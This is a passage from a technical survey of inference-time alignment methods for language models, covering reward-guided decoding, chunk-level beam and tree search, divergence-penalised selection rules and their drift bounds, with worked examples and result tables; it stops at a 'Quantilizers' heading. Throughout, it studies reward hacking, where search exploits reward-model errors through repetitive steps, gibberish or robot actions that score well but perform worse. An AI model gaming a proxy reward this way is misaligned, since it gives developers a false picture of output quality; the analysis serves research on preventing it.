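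Reward models usually learn from comparisons between finished responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that this training does not constrain the scores of unfinished responses. A model could fit the comparisons perfectly while scoring every unfinished response zero. ARGS would then have no guidance until the last token.

Real reward models are neural networks that generalise from finished text to similar unfinished text, so their scores for fragments are not completely arbitrary. But these scores can be poor predictors of the final reward. In *TreeBoN*, a paper on tree search, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that for responses longer than 128 tokens, the reward after a third of the text had little correlation with the reward for the whole response.

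*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive correlation for process reward models, which developers use to judge partial work. The paper includes a general-purpose reward model trained on human preferences in this category, so the problem may vary between reward models.

Some of the error may come from judging a fragment as if it were the whole answer. A later implementation of ARGS, in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), adds an end-of-text marker after each candidate token before scoring it. The reward model then rates the response as though it stopped there, which favours tokens that make the text look good immediately. When Khanov and colleagues increased w, the average reward rose and then fell, and they suggested that a high weight favours short-term rewards. One of their sample outputs, on choosing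 winter gloves, has seven sentences in a row that begin "They are also".

Rashid and colleagues also trained a reward model on fragments, assuming that the beginning of a preferred response is better than the beginning of a rejected one. With enough data, the gap between two fragments' scores reflects the probability that the first will lead to the preferred response. They sampled tokens using the same kind of score as ARGS and used a separate reward model to rate the finished responses.

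| Task | Unguided sampling | ARGS | Trained on fragments | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| General instructions | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

ARGS improved on unguided sampling in all three tasks, so its fragment scores carried some useful information. Training on fragments helped most with summaries. In dialogue, the advantage of this training over ARGS was smaller than the standard error. Best-of-10, which scores only finished responses, did much better than both methods on dialogue and general instructions, but it has to generate ten responses.

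*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) changed the reward model so that a response's reward is the sum of separate terms, one for each token. The paper compared GenARM and ARGS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 preferred ARGS to DPO in 24% of comparisons and preferred DPO in 71%. GenARM roughly matched DPO, winning 48% and losing 45%. In a further test with other models, ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses got longer.

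ARGS does much worse in these results than in those of Khanov and colleagues, who found that it scored slightly higher than both DPO and PPO on small OPT models. However, those scores came from the same reward model that had guided ARGS. GPT-4 also rated ARGS above PPO in their tests.

Neither remedy samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Rashid and colleagues prove that their fragment rewards define a different KL-penalised optimum for each length of text, and that each token's probability comes from the ratio of two of these optima. GenARM normalises the probabilities at every token, whereas the tilted distribution is normalised only once, over complete responses.

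### Raising the weight and capping the reward

Wang and colleagues tested what happens to ARGS as the weight on the reward, w, increases. They used the greedy version with Qwen3-8B, a newer model than those in the original experiments, and set w to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. At each setting, the model answered 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with the model's answers without ARGS.

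There was no sign of reward hacking at w = 0.5. At higher weights the average proxy reward kept rising, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided answer more than 60% of the time. Overoptimisation therefore occurred even though the score included the reference model.

They then capped the reward at each token. Caps of 5 and 2 both lowered the average proxy reward and improved the ratings GPT-4 gave at the higher weights. With the cap of 2, reward hacking did not occur at any weight they tried.

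The four-response example shows why a cap can help. If we cap rewards at 3, C and D have the same reward, so the greedy rule always chooses C over D, however large w is, because C is more likely under the reference model. But a cap of 2 also removes the difference between B and C, so the rule settles on B, and the true reward is 2 instead of 3.

A general bound on drift follows from the sampling version of the rule. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and B. Multiplying a token's probability by exp(w × reward) raises it by a factor of at most e^(wB). Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one can't raise them further, because none of these factors is below 1. Over T tokens, no response can become more than e^(wBT) times as likely as under the reference model, so

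KL ≤ wBT = TB/β

Wang and colleagues prove this bound. It caps the density ratio as well as the KL divergence, as the limit of n does in best-of-n, but this cap compounds with every token. With w = 1.5, B = 2 and 128 tokens, the bound is 384 nats, which is too loose to guarantee good behaviour.

The bound also doesn't strictly apply to their experiment, because greedy decoding has a large KL divergence even when w is zero, and the experiment set a maximum reward but no minimum. A related argument covers the greedy version. If the candidates' rewards at some step differ by at most B, the chosen token must be at least e^(−wB) times as likely as the reference model's most likely token, which would otherwise have scored higher. At w = 2, the chosen token can be up to 55 times less likely than the top token if rewards differ by at most 2, and up to about 485 million times less likely if they differ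 by at most 10. Limiting the choice to k candidates is a weaker safeguard, because when the reference model gives one token almost all the probability, even the second most likely token can be extremely unlikely.

Capping removes the differences between the best candidates, so Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the reward with an S-shaped function of it. This function is close to zero for poor candidates and close to B for good ones, with a dividing line that depends on the candidates' rewards and probabilities at each step. On a dataset of Reddit questions, the average reward was 3.40 with the S-shaped function, 3.29 with a simple cap and 3.26 with unmodified ARGS. Across four combinations of model and dataset, GPT-4 rated answers produced with the S-shaped function at least as good as those from unmodified ARGS between 59% and 75% of the time.

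## Beam and tree search over chunks of text

ARGS selects one token at a time, while best-of-n selects among finished responses. Chunk-level beam search falls between the two. It extends several partial responses by a few tokens each, discards the worst, and repeats until the text is complete. Zhou and colleagues designed it for weak-to-strong search, in which small language models steer a large frozen one.

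### The algorithm and its score

The search has three settings: the number of partial responses it keeps (W), the number of continuations it samples for each (K), and the length of a chunk in tokens (L). It starts with W copies of the prompt. In each round, it samples K chunks from the frozen model for every partial response, which gives WK candidates, then scores them all and keeps the best W. When all W responses are complete, it returns the one with the highest score.

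The large frozen model is the reference model, π_ref. The scores come from two small models, one tuned on human preferences and the other the same model before that tuning:

score(f) = log p_tuned(f) − log p_untuned(f)

Here f is the whole text so far, including the new chunk. If the small models use a different vocabulary, the software converts the chunk to plain text and splits it into tokens again.

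If tuning took the small model exactly to the optimum of its own KL-penalised objective, then p_tuned(y) = p_untuned(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The score of a finished response is then r(y)/β − log Z, which ranks responses in the same order as the reward r.

For unfinished responses, it is also a value, meaning an estimate of how well the text is likely to turn out. The probability of a fragment is the total probability of all the responses that begin with it. Adding these up under the tuned model gives

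score(f) = log E[ exp(r(y)/β) | y begins with f ] − log Z

where the average is over the untuned small model's continuations. Apart from the factor β and a constant, this is the correct fragment reward from the previous section, which was too expensive to compute directly. In the two-token version of the example, the tilted distribution gives the opening u a probability of 0.216, against 0.51 originally, so its score is −0.86. The opening v scores 0.47. Multiplying by β = 0.8 and adding β log Z gives 1.48 and 2.54, the values calculated there.

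In practice, tuning only approximates the optimum. The average also describes how the small model would continue, while the large model writes the actual continuation. If the large model can finish a difficult argument that the small one can't, the argument's opening may score too low. The score is also still a proxy reward, so if the small model learned from a reward that is too high for D, D scores 2.29 and C only 1.04.

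*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs problems in which beam search fails, even with exact values, unless the number of partial responses it keeps grows exponentially with the length of the text.

### Best-of-n and token-level search as special cases

Chunk-level beam search is equivalent to best-of-n when W = 1, K = n and chunks are long enough to hold a whole response. It is also equivalent when W = n and K = 1, whatever the chunk length, because each partial response has only one continuation and the search discards nothing until the end.

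With L = 1 and unlimited K, the method becomes ordinary token-level beam search, where every token in the vocabulary is a candidate. The large model then has no influence on the result, because the score depends only on the two small models. ARGS avoids this by including the frozen model's log-probability in its score. Zhou and colleagues note that token-level search would need to include the KL constraint in its objective, which is difficult when the models have different vocabularies or the large model's probabilities are hidden.

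### How drift accumulates

Zhou and colleagues rely on limited sampling to enforce the KL constraint, but they warn that steering harder, with a larger WK or a smaller L, may cause large KL divergence and overoptimisation. For W = 1, the chain rule for KL divergence gives a way to check how much sampling limits drift. The divergence of the whole response is the sum, over chunks, of the average divergence of each chunk given the text before it. Each chunk is the winner of a best-of-K selection, so with T chunks

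KL ≤ T × [ log K − (K−1)/K ]

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to plot the drift of a similar search. With K = 4, each chunk adds at most 0.64 nats of drift, so ten chunks add at most 6.4. Best-of-n reaches the same bound when it samples about 1,600 full responses, but the chunk search samples only as many tokens as four full responses contain.

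The limit on individual responses loosens even faster, because each chunk can become up to K times as likely. Over T chunks, the density ratio can reach K^T, or about a million for K = 4 and ten chunks. Suppose the frozen model writes each chunk of a ten-chunk response with probability 1/4, and the scorer prefers each one to its alternatives. The frozen model writes the whole response about once in a million tries. The search picks each chunk with probability 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68, so it returns the whole response 2.2% of the time. Best-of-4 could return it at most four times in a million, and best-of-1,600 at most 0.15% of the time.

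These are upper bounds, and the actual drift can be much smaller. Once a sentence is under way, the next few tokens are often nearly certain, so the K samples may be identical. If the frozen model generates one chunk 90% of the time and the scorer ranks it highest, that step adds only 0.10 nats. The bounds are probably loosest for short chunks, where repeats are most common.

A counting argument gives a similar limit for wider beams. Each surviving copy of a response's beginning has K sampled continuations, so the finished response y appears at most W × K^T × π_ref(y) times on average. No response can therefore become more than W × K^T times as likely as under the reference model. The following settings all sample as many tokens as 16 full responses, with each response divided into ten chunks.

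| W | K | Limit on density ratio | Upper bound on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (best-of-16) | 1 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 8,192 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.2 million | 15.2 |
| 1 | 16 | 1.1 trillion | 18.4 |

Sampling limits drift, but the KL bound grows in proportion to the number of chunks. A search with fixed settings therefore has a looser limit on a long answer than on a short one, whereas Zhou and colleagues started from a constraint with a fixed limit, ε.

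More drift isn't always worse. In the four-response example, let the frozen model be the original π_ref, score fragments with the tilted distribution at β = 0.8, and search over two chunks with W = 1 and K = 4. The result depends on which responses share an opening.

| Method | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.551 | 0.039 | 0.56 | 2.41 |
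| Two chunks, D begins like A | 0.063 | 0.131 | 0.801 | 0.005 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| Two chunks, D begins like C | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.481 | 0.110 | 0.63 | 2.20 |

If D begins like the mediocre response A, the search usually discards that opening and never reaches D. If D begins like C, the search selects their shared opening and then often chooses D, making it 11 times as likely as under the reference model. The search with the larger KL divergence has the higher true reward because it shifts probability towards C.

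### Results with small guides

Zhou and colleagues first judged the results with gold reward models. They tuned gpt2 (124 million parameters) on preferences that the gold models had generated. Then they used the tuned and untuned versions of gpt2 to steer four pretrained models with 774 million to 8 billion parameters, setting W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5.

In summarisation, chunk-level search achieved much higher gold rewards than best-of-16 and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. In writing positive film reviews, it came second to emulated fine-tuning, which adds the small models' log-probability difference to the large model's log-probabilities at every token. Emulated fine-tuning requires the models to share a vocabulary, and the weight on the difference must be chosen carefully.

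With WK fixed at 16, the best settings for film reviews were W = 1 and K = 16, with short chunks. For summaries they were W = 8 and K = 2, with chunks of intermediate length. Zhou and colleagues suggest that keeping several partial summaries helps the search avoid local optima. The tighter limit on drift at W = 8 may also have helped, but they measured rewards, not KL divergence, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

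AlpacaEval 2.0 is a harder test with 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the win rate is corrected for length. Zhou and colleagues used two existing pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, as guides. The table gives win rates in percent. Best-of-n uses the same scores and samples the same number of tokens as chunk-level search.

| Frozen model | Unguided | Zephyr: best-of-n | Zephyr: chunks | Tulu: best-of-n | Tulu: chunks |
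|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

The tuned guides had win rates of only 13.2% (Zephyr) and 9.5% (Tulu), yet they improved much stronger models. Chunk-level search beat best-of-n in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Some of these gaps are too small to be reliable with 805 prompts. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with Zephyr, best-of-4 alone provided 3.6 of the 4.1 points gained.

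The searches were also fairly mild. The smaller models used W = K = 4 with 30-token chunks, and the 70-billion-parameter models used W = K = 2. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the chunks were 100 tokens because its interface reprocesses the whole text for each new chunk.

### Other searches over chunks

The stated objective of TreeBoN, the tree search by Qiu and colleagues, is to maximise the reward, with no KL constraint. TreeBoN starts with a set of short openings, discards those with low scores, and branches from the rest. It scores fragments with a weighted sum of token-level log-probability differences between a DPO-tuned model and its untuned version, much like the score of Zhou and colleagues. With equal computation, TreeBoN won around 60% of comparisons with best-of-n on most datasets and 65% on TutorEval, a tutoring benchmark. With 6.3% of the computation, it still won 55%.

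Quamar and colleagues start from the tilted distribution but let β approach zero, so their method, AdaSearch, always keeps the highest-scoring chunk. Its main idea is to sample more candidates for early chunks than for later ones, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each chunk. In this example, the change lowers the KL bound slightly, from 1.73 to 1.58 nats, and the density ratio limit from 81 to 36.

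How a search divides its samples among chunks can matter as much as how far it is allowed to drift. Reversing a schedule leaves both limits unchanged, but in the main comparison on four datasets, schedules that started with many samples did better than uniform ones, and those that ended with many samples did worst. The reward model's scores varied most for the first chunk, and their variance had fallen by more than 75% by the fourth.

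Mudgal and colleagues train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict the average reward of the responses that the frozen model would write from a given fragment. In the two-token example with A and D sharing an opening, this average is 1.06 for u and 2.39 for v. The tuned-model score corresponds to higher values, 1.48 and 2.54, because the exponential gives more weight to high-scoring continuations such as D.

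The prefix scorer can adjust the probability of each token, or it can pick the best of K blocks, which is chunk-level search with W = 1. When the reward was the length of the reply, the block method with K = 6 produced about the same length as best-of-50. It needed far fewer samples, but the estimated drift was about the same. For example, the KL bound is 2.88 nats for three blocks at K = 6 and 2.93 nats for best-of-50.

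Block selection substantially improved win rates on helpful and harmless dialogue, but it did not match best-of-n at the same KL there or on summaries. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off. This may be partly because Mudgal and colleagues plotted upper bounds on KL rather than actual values, and these bounds are likely to overstate drift most for short blocks. They also limited their comparison to KL values below 10 nats because earlier work had found significant overfitting beyond that.

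### A tree search with a KL term

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, explores many possible continuations before choosing each move. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to generating text with models trained by PPO. PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the final reward of unfinished text. Developers usually discard the value model after training, but the paper's method, PPO-MCTS, uses it to guide the search.

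The software runs a series of simulations to choose each token. Each simulation follows the tree of possible continuations, favouring branches with high estimated values, high probability under the policy, and few previous visits. When it reaches an unexplored branch, it adds the k most likely next tokens, scores the text with the value model, and updates the estimates for every earlier step on that path. After the simulations, the software is more likely to choose tokens with more visits. With 50 simulations per token, this takes up to 100 times as long as ordinary sampling.

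Unlike the other searches here, PPO-MCTS has a KL term in its value estimates. At each step it subtracts β log( p_PPO(token)/p_0(token) ), where p_0 is the model before PPO training. This is the same penalty that PPO uses in training, but it has a different effect in a search, because the final text no longer comes from p_PPO. If s is the search's own distribution and we ignore discounting of later rewards, the average penalty is

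β × [ KL(s‖p_0) − KL(s‖p_PPO) ]

The second part cancels the drift that the search adds beyond the trained policy. Suppose both p_0 and p_PPO give a token a probability of 10%, and the search chooses it every time. The search has drifted by 2.3 nats, but the penalty is zero. The penalty discourages tokens that PPO made more likely, but doesn't measure how strongly the search concentrates on them.

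Liu and colleagues include an approximation that drops the term, which they say brings "more risk for reward hacking". They needed it in their chatbot experiment because PPO training had rescaled rewards and varied β. The human-judged win rate in that experiment was still 5 percentage points higher than PPO's.

They kept the KL term, with β = 0.15, for a task that required positive continuations of negative text. PPO-MCTS succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 52.4% for the PPO policy. Best-of-50 reached 51.5% when the value model ranked the samples and 72.2% when the reward model did. Training PPO for nine times as many steps reached 86.3%, but the resulting text was less predictable under a separate language model, a sign of lower fluency.

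Human judges preferred PPO-MCTS on sentiment but preferred the PPO policy on relevance and, for negative text, fluency, which the success rate does not measure. When the goal was positive text, they favored PPO-MCTS on sentiment by 49% to 27% and the PPO policy on relevance by 44% to 37%. When the goal was negative text, they favored PPO-MCTS on sentiment by 47% to 29%, but the PPO policy on relevance by 50% to 30% and on fluency by 44% to 34%.

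### When more search makes answers worse

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a PaLM 2 model. After each step of a solution, a process reward model estimated how likely the PaLM 2 model was to reach the right answer from there. Both methods added up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer, then chose the answer with the highest total.

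Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell below best-of-n. Larger budgets reduced beam search's accuracy on the easier problems but not that of best-of-n. Beam search stayed ahead on moderately hard problems, and no method made much progress on the hardest ones.

Some of the search's solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. The researchers conclude that the search was exploiting the reward model's errors. They argue that the reward model already scores most solutions to the easier problems correctly, so further optimisation mainly amplifies irrelevant features that it scores highly.

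They also tried looking ahead, by letting the model write up to three more steps before scoring each candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but it generally did worst for the same budget, partly because looking three steps ahead uses four times as many samples. The researchers also see it as the strongest optimiser, and so the most exposed to the reward model's errors.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) directly measured the gap between proxy and true reward in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Each time the robot replanned, the model proposed N short sequences of actions. A verifier predicted where each would lead and selected the one with the best combined score for safety and progress, which amounts to chunk-level search with W = 1. As N increased from 5 to 50, the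 verifier's score for the selected actions rose, while an accurate simulator's score for the same actions fell.

Searches can also fail by discarding every good option. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how often beam search and independent sampling produced at least one correct solution. They used two seven-billion-parameter models and gave beam search eight candidates per surviving path at each step. With a process reward model on GSM8K, beam search succeeded over 20 percentage points more often than independent sampling when each method produced one solution. When each produced 32, beam search succeeded about 5 points less often on GSM8K and nearly 30 points less often on the harder MATH problems.

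A second type of scorer, trained only on final answers, showed the same pattern. Between 77% and 89% of its failures occurred because the search generated a promising partial solution and then discarded it. This is a loss of variety but not necessarily overoptimisation, because the test does not depend on which answer the system would finally return. This may also explain why Yu and colleagues found the largest losses on hard problems, where few partial solutions are worth keeping, while the PaLM 2 experiment found a decline on easy ones.

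Whether a wider search helps can depend on the quality of the scorer. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was a process reward model, and the other was the language model's own confidence in its text, which needs no extra training. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no selection to a beam width of 4, the widest they tested.

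| Model | Own confidence | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

They explain this with a model in which one correct candidate competes with n − 1 wrong ones. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates exceeds their average by roughly σ√(2 log(n−1)), so they predict that search stops helping beyond

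n = 1 + exp( Δ²/(2σ²) )

The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. The formula shows why a slightly better scorer can support a much wider search, but it doesn't explain the losses in the table. In this model, the correct candidate is always more likely to score highest than any one of the wrong ones, so choosing the highest score is never worse than choosing at random. The losses suggest a systematic fault in the confidence scores, which may be too high for fluent but wrong steps.

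An alternative is to rank partial responses by their probability under the frozen model and use the reward model only to choose among the finished ones. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of search. If the frozen model gives each correct token a probability of 1/C, ordinary beam search can need on the order of C² samples per step, because rare tokens that appear in the sample can crowd out the correct text. Discarding tokens that appear too rarely reduces the requirement to roughly C. It also stops the search from building a response out of tokens that the frozen model hardly ever writes.

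The guarantee assumes that, at every length, the beginning of the best response is more probable than any other beginning of that length. Greedy decoding with access to the token probabilities would then find the best response without any search. He and colleagues construct a case where this assumption fails and a search that keeps one partial response loses the best response at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

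## Selection rules with a divergence penalty built in

In most of the searches described so far, drawing more candidates also loosens the limit on drift. The rules in this section separate the number of candidates from that limit. They still draw and score a batch of candidates, but a second parameter sets the target distribution, and extra candidates mostly bring the output closer to it.

### Accepting candidates above a threshold

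Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to avoid the reward hacking they had found in best-of-n. The developer chooses N, the number of candidates, and β, the strength of the penalty. The software then

1. draws N responses from the reference model and scores them;
2. finds the threshold λ at which max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β), averaged over the candidates, equals 1;
3. goes through the candidates in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, r(y) − λ), and returns the first one it accepts.

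The threshold λ is easy to compute. If the k highest-scoring candidates lie above it, their scores must exceed it by Nβ in total, so λ = (their total score − Nβ)/k. The software sorts the scores and tries values of k until λ falls between the kth score and the next one.

The last step accepts a candidate above the threshold with probability (r(y) − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible reward. The theory uses a fresh batch of N responses for this step, but the experiments reused the first batch. If this step accepts nothing, the theoretical version returns one more random draw, while the experimental version falls back on best-of-n.

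For the four-response example with β = 0.5, the reference model's exact probabilities give λ = 1.42. A scores below λ, so the rule never returns it. The rule accepts B 22% of the time, C 61% of the time and D every time, and it needs about five draws on average to accept a response. Because the reference model rarely generates D, the output is still mostly C, with probabilities of 0.348 for B, 0.600 for C and 0.052 for D. The average true reward is 2.50.

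### Why the penalty is a chi-squared divergence

This procedure samples from the optimum of an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared one:

E_π[ r(y) ] − β χ²(π‖π_ref), with χ² = ½ E_π_ref[ (w(y) − 1)² ]

Here w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) is the density ratio, and the factor of ½ makes this χ² half the divergence that Mroueh bounds. The ratios must average 1 under the reference model. Setting the derivative with respect to each w(y) to zero gives r(y) − β(w(y) − 1) = μ, where μ is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. With λ = μ − β, this becomes w(y) = (r(y) − λ)/β. Ratios can't be negative, so any response that scores below λ gets zero. The second step above uses these weights, and accepting draws in proportion to them yields the optimal distribution.

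The density ratio therefore rises linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The chi-squared penalty grows much faster at large ratios. At a ratio of 100, a further increase raises the penalty by 99β per unit, compared with 5.6β under KL. The earlier policy that returns a one-in-a-billion response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats but a χ² of about 50,000.

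The chi-squared penalty is the natural partner of ε², the reward model's squared error. As in the bound for best-of-n, the proxy's average error on a policy's outputs is at most √(E_π_ref[w²] × ε²), and E_π_ref[w²] equals 1 + 2χ². Since the square root of a product is at most the average of its two factors, however we rescale them, it follows that

true reward ≥ proxy reward − β χ² − ( β/2 + ε²/(2β) )

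The part in brackets is the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised objective also maximises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. The method is pessimistic in this sense. In the example at β = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is 1.90, well below the actual 2.50. A small KL divergence gives no such guarantee because it allows a few very large ratios.

Huang and colleagues bound the regret, up to a constant factor, by √(C × ε²) + βC + ε²/β, where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. At β = ε/√C the three terms are equal, and the bound matches the limit that applies to every method, which best-of-n can't always reach. In the example, with a comparison policy that always returns response C, the formula gives β = 0.17. The true reward there is 2.69, close to the maximum of 2.71 at β = 0.21. But a developer normally doesn't know the coverage coefficient or ε, so β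 still requires tuning. In the example, the true reward is only 1.43 at β = 0.02, and at β = 0.01 the rule always returns response D.

For any fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, because the target distribution does not depend on N. Performance may still decline as N grows if a small batch happens to do better than the target distribution, but it won't fall below the guaranteed level. Huang and colleagues suggest making N as large as the budget allows and tuning only β.

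The number of candidates needed is about R/β times a logarithmic factor. With R = 1, C close to 1 and ε = 0.01, this is a few hundred or more, compared with about 22 for best-of-n at its best setting. The linear weights also help here, because rejection sampling needs a number of draws proportional to the largest density ratio. That ratio is at most about R/β with linear weights, but can be as large as exp(R/β) for the KL-tilted distribution.

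### Results against best-of-n

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, on college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark, and on 512 competition problems from MATH. They compare InferenceTimePessimism at its best β with best-of-n at n = 8,192. The figures below are percentage changes in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single draw, for their weakest and largest reward models.

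| Reference model | OASST: pessimism | OASST: best-of-n | ArmoRM: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.87 | −5.61 | +12.44 | +13.12 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.25 | −3.06 | +4.79 | +5.87 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.15 | −12.10 | +53.19 | +63.69 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.20 | −4.35 | +29.66 | +30.49 |

With the weak reward model, the penalty turned every loss into a gain, though two of the gains are smaller than their standard errors. With ArmoRM, best-of-n did better than the penalized rule for all four models, and for Mistral-7B the difference was far larger than the standard error. A small enough β makes the penalized rule almost identical to best-of-n, so the range of β tested probably did not go low enough for Mistral-7B.

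Results on the other benchmarks were also mixed. On MATH with OASST, Mistral-7B gained 10.3% under the penalty and lost 20.1% under best-of-n. With ArmoRM, best-of-n did better than the penalty for Mistral-7B (102.1% against 91.4%) but worse for Phi-3-Mini (21.7% against 26.7%). On MMLU, the standard errors were mostly larger than the differences. A small trial on 128 open-ended AlpacaEval instructions was too noisy to show which method was better.

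This comparison favours the penalty, because the researchers tuned β but not n. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well. Sriraman and Block read the same experiments as showing that tuned best-of-n mostly did better, with either higher accuracy or fewer samples. Both papers give the explanation discussed earlier, that best-of-n is already close to optimal on right-or-wrong tasks. The experiments therefore support the claim that the penalty protects a developer who has chosen far too large an n with a poor reward model, but they don't show that it beats careful tuning.

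The protection depends on β. For Mistral-7B, accuracy declined less as N grew than it did under best-of-n across a fairly wide range of β, but avoiding the decline entirely usually required tuning β. Accuracy also dipped at small β and small N, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the method falling back on best-of-n.

### Drawing from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which draws N candidates, keeps the highest-scoring N/M (rounded up), and returns one of those at random. With N = 100 and M = 4, it picks at random from the best 25. If N is no larger than M, it keeps only one candidate and is the same as best-of-N.

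They derive the rule from another penalised objective:

E_π[ r(y) ] − R × E_π_ref[ max(0, w(y) − M) ]

This penalty is zero for density ratios up to M and increases by R for each unit above M. No reward exceeds R, so raising a ratio past M can never improve the penalized objective, and the penalty acts as a hard cap. Under this cap, expected reward is highest when the top-scoring responses each get a ratio of M until their probabilities sum to 1, which happens once they cover 1/M of the reference model's distribution. The optimum is therefore the reference model restricted to its top 1/M by proxy reward.

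The cap also holds for finite batches. If the rule keeps k candidates, it returns each with probability 1/k. On average, N × π_ref(y) of the N draws are copies of y, so the rule returns y with probability at most N × π_ref(y)/k. Since k is at least N/M, this probability is at most M × π_ref(y), however large N is.

In the example with M = 4, the top quarter contains all of D and C, which together cover 0.20, and the remaining 0.05 comes from B. The next table compares the result with the earlier methods. Its last column shows what happens if D's proxy reward rises from 4 to 8.

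| Rule | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | True reward | True reward if D scores 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.551 | 0.039 | 0.56 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.8 | 0.117 | 0.244 | 0.540 | 0.099 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 0.14 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.348 | 0.600 | 0.052 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 2.31 |
| Top quarter | 0 | 0.200 | 0.760 | 0.040 | 1.03 | 2.68 | 2.68 |

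The top quarter has the largest KL divergence and the highest true reward. Best-of-4 has the same cap on density ratios but often stays below it, and it still returns A when all four draws are A. The top-quarter rule is the same as best-of-4 when N = 4, with a true reward of 2.41. Its true reward rises to 2.53 at N = 8 and about 2.67 at N = 100, by which point best-of-n has fallen to 1.10.

M still needs tuning. The true reward peaks at 2.85 when M = 5, but it is 1.50 at M = 50, and at M = 100 the rule returns only D. Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate regret is at most a constant times

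E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/N

where ε_pw is the share of response pairs that the reward model misranks and E_M measures how far the comparison policy's density ratios exceed M. Only the last part depends on N, and it shrinks. If the evaluation compares responses with those of a model other than the reference model, that part becomes √(M/N), so the rule may need many more candidates.

The rule takes hardly more compute than best-of-n with the same N, because it adds only a sort and a random choice. Sriraman and Block report no experiments with it and expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when a developer doesn't mind tuning n.

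### Ranks and sizes

Sriraman and Block also prove that for any factor, however large, there is a problem on which the chi-squared rule has at least that many times the win-rate regret of their top-fraction rule, even with the best β.

Their construction has three responses, which we can assign example numbers. The reference model produces an ordinary response 95% of the time, a good one 4.99% of the time and a bad one 0.01% of the time. The proxy rewards are 0 for the ordinary response, 0.001 for the good one and 1 for the bad one. The good response has the highest true reward and the bad one has the lowest.

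With M = 20, the top-fraction rule returns the good response 99.8% of the time, which gives it a true win rate of 0.97 against the reference model. The chi-squared rule can't raise the win rate above 0.5 at any β. Its weights depend on the size of the scores, and the good response scores barely more than the ordinary one, so any β that increases the good response's weight increases the bad one's far more.

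The reward model in this problem ranks almost every pair correctly but gets the sizes of the rewards badly wrong, which suits a rule that uses only ranks. If the sizes are informative, a top-fraction rule loses useful information, because it treats an excellent response the same as one that barely qualifies. For expected reward, Huang and colleagues' argument for best-of-n also applies to the top-fraction rule, with M in place of n, but it gives no better guarantee. Which rule is preferable therefore depends on whether the reward model's scores are informative beyond their order, which seems doubtful at the extremes for models trained only on pairwise comparisons.

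### Quantilizers

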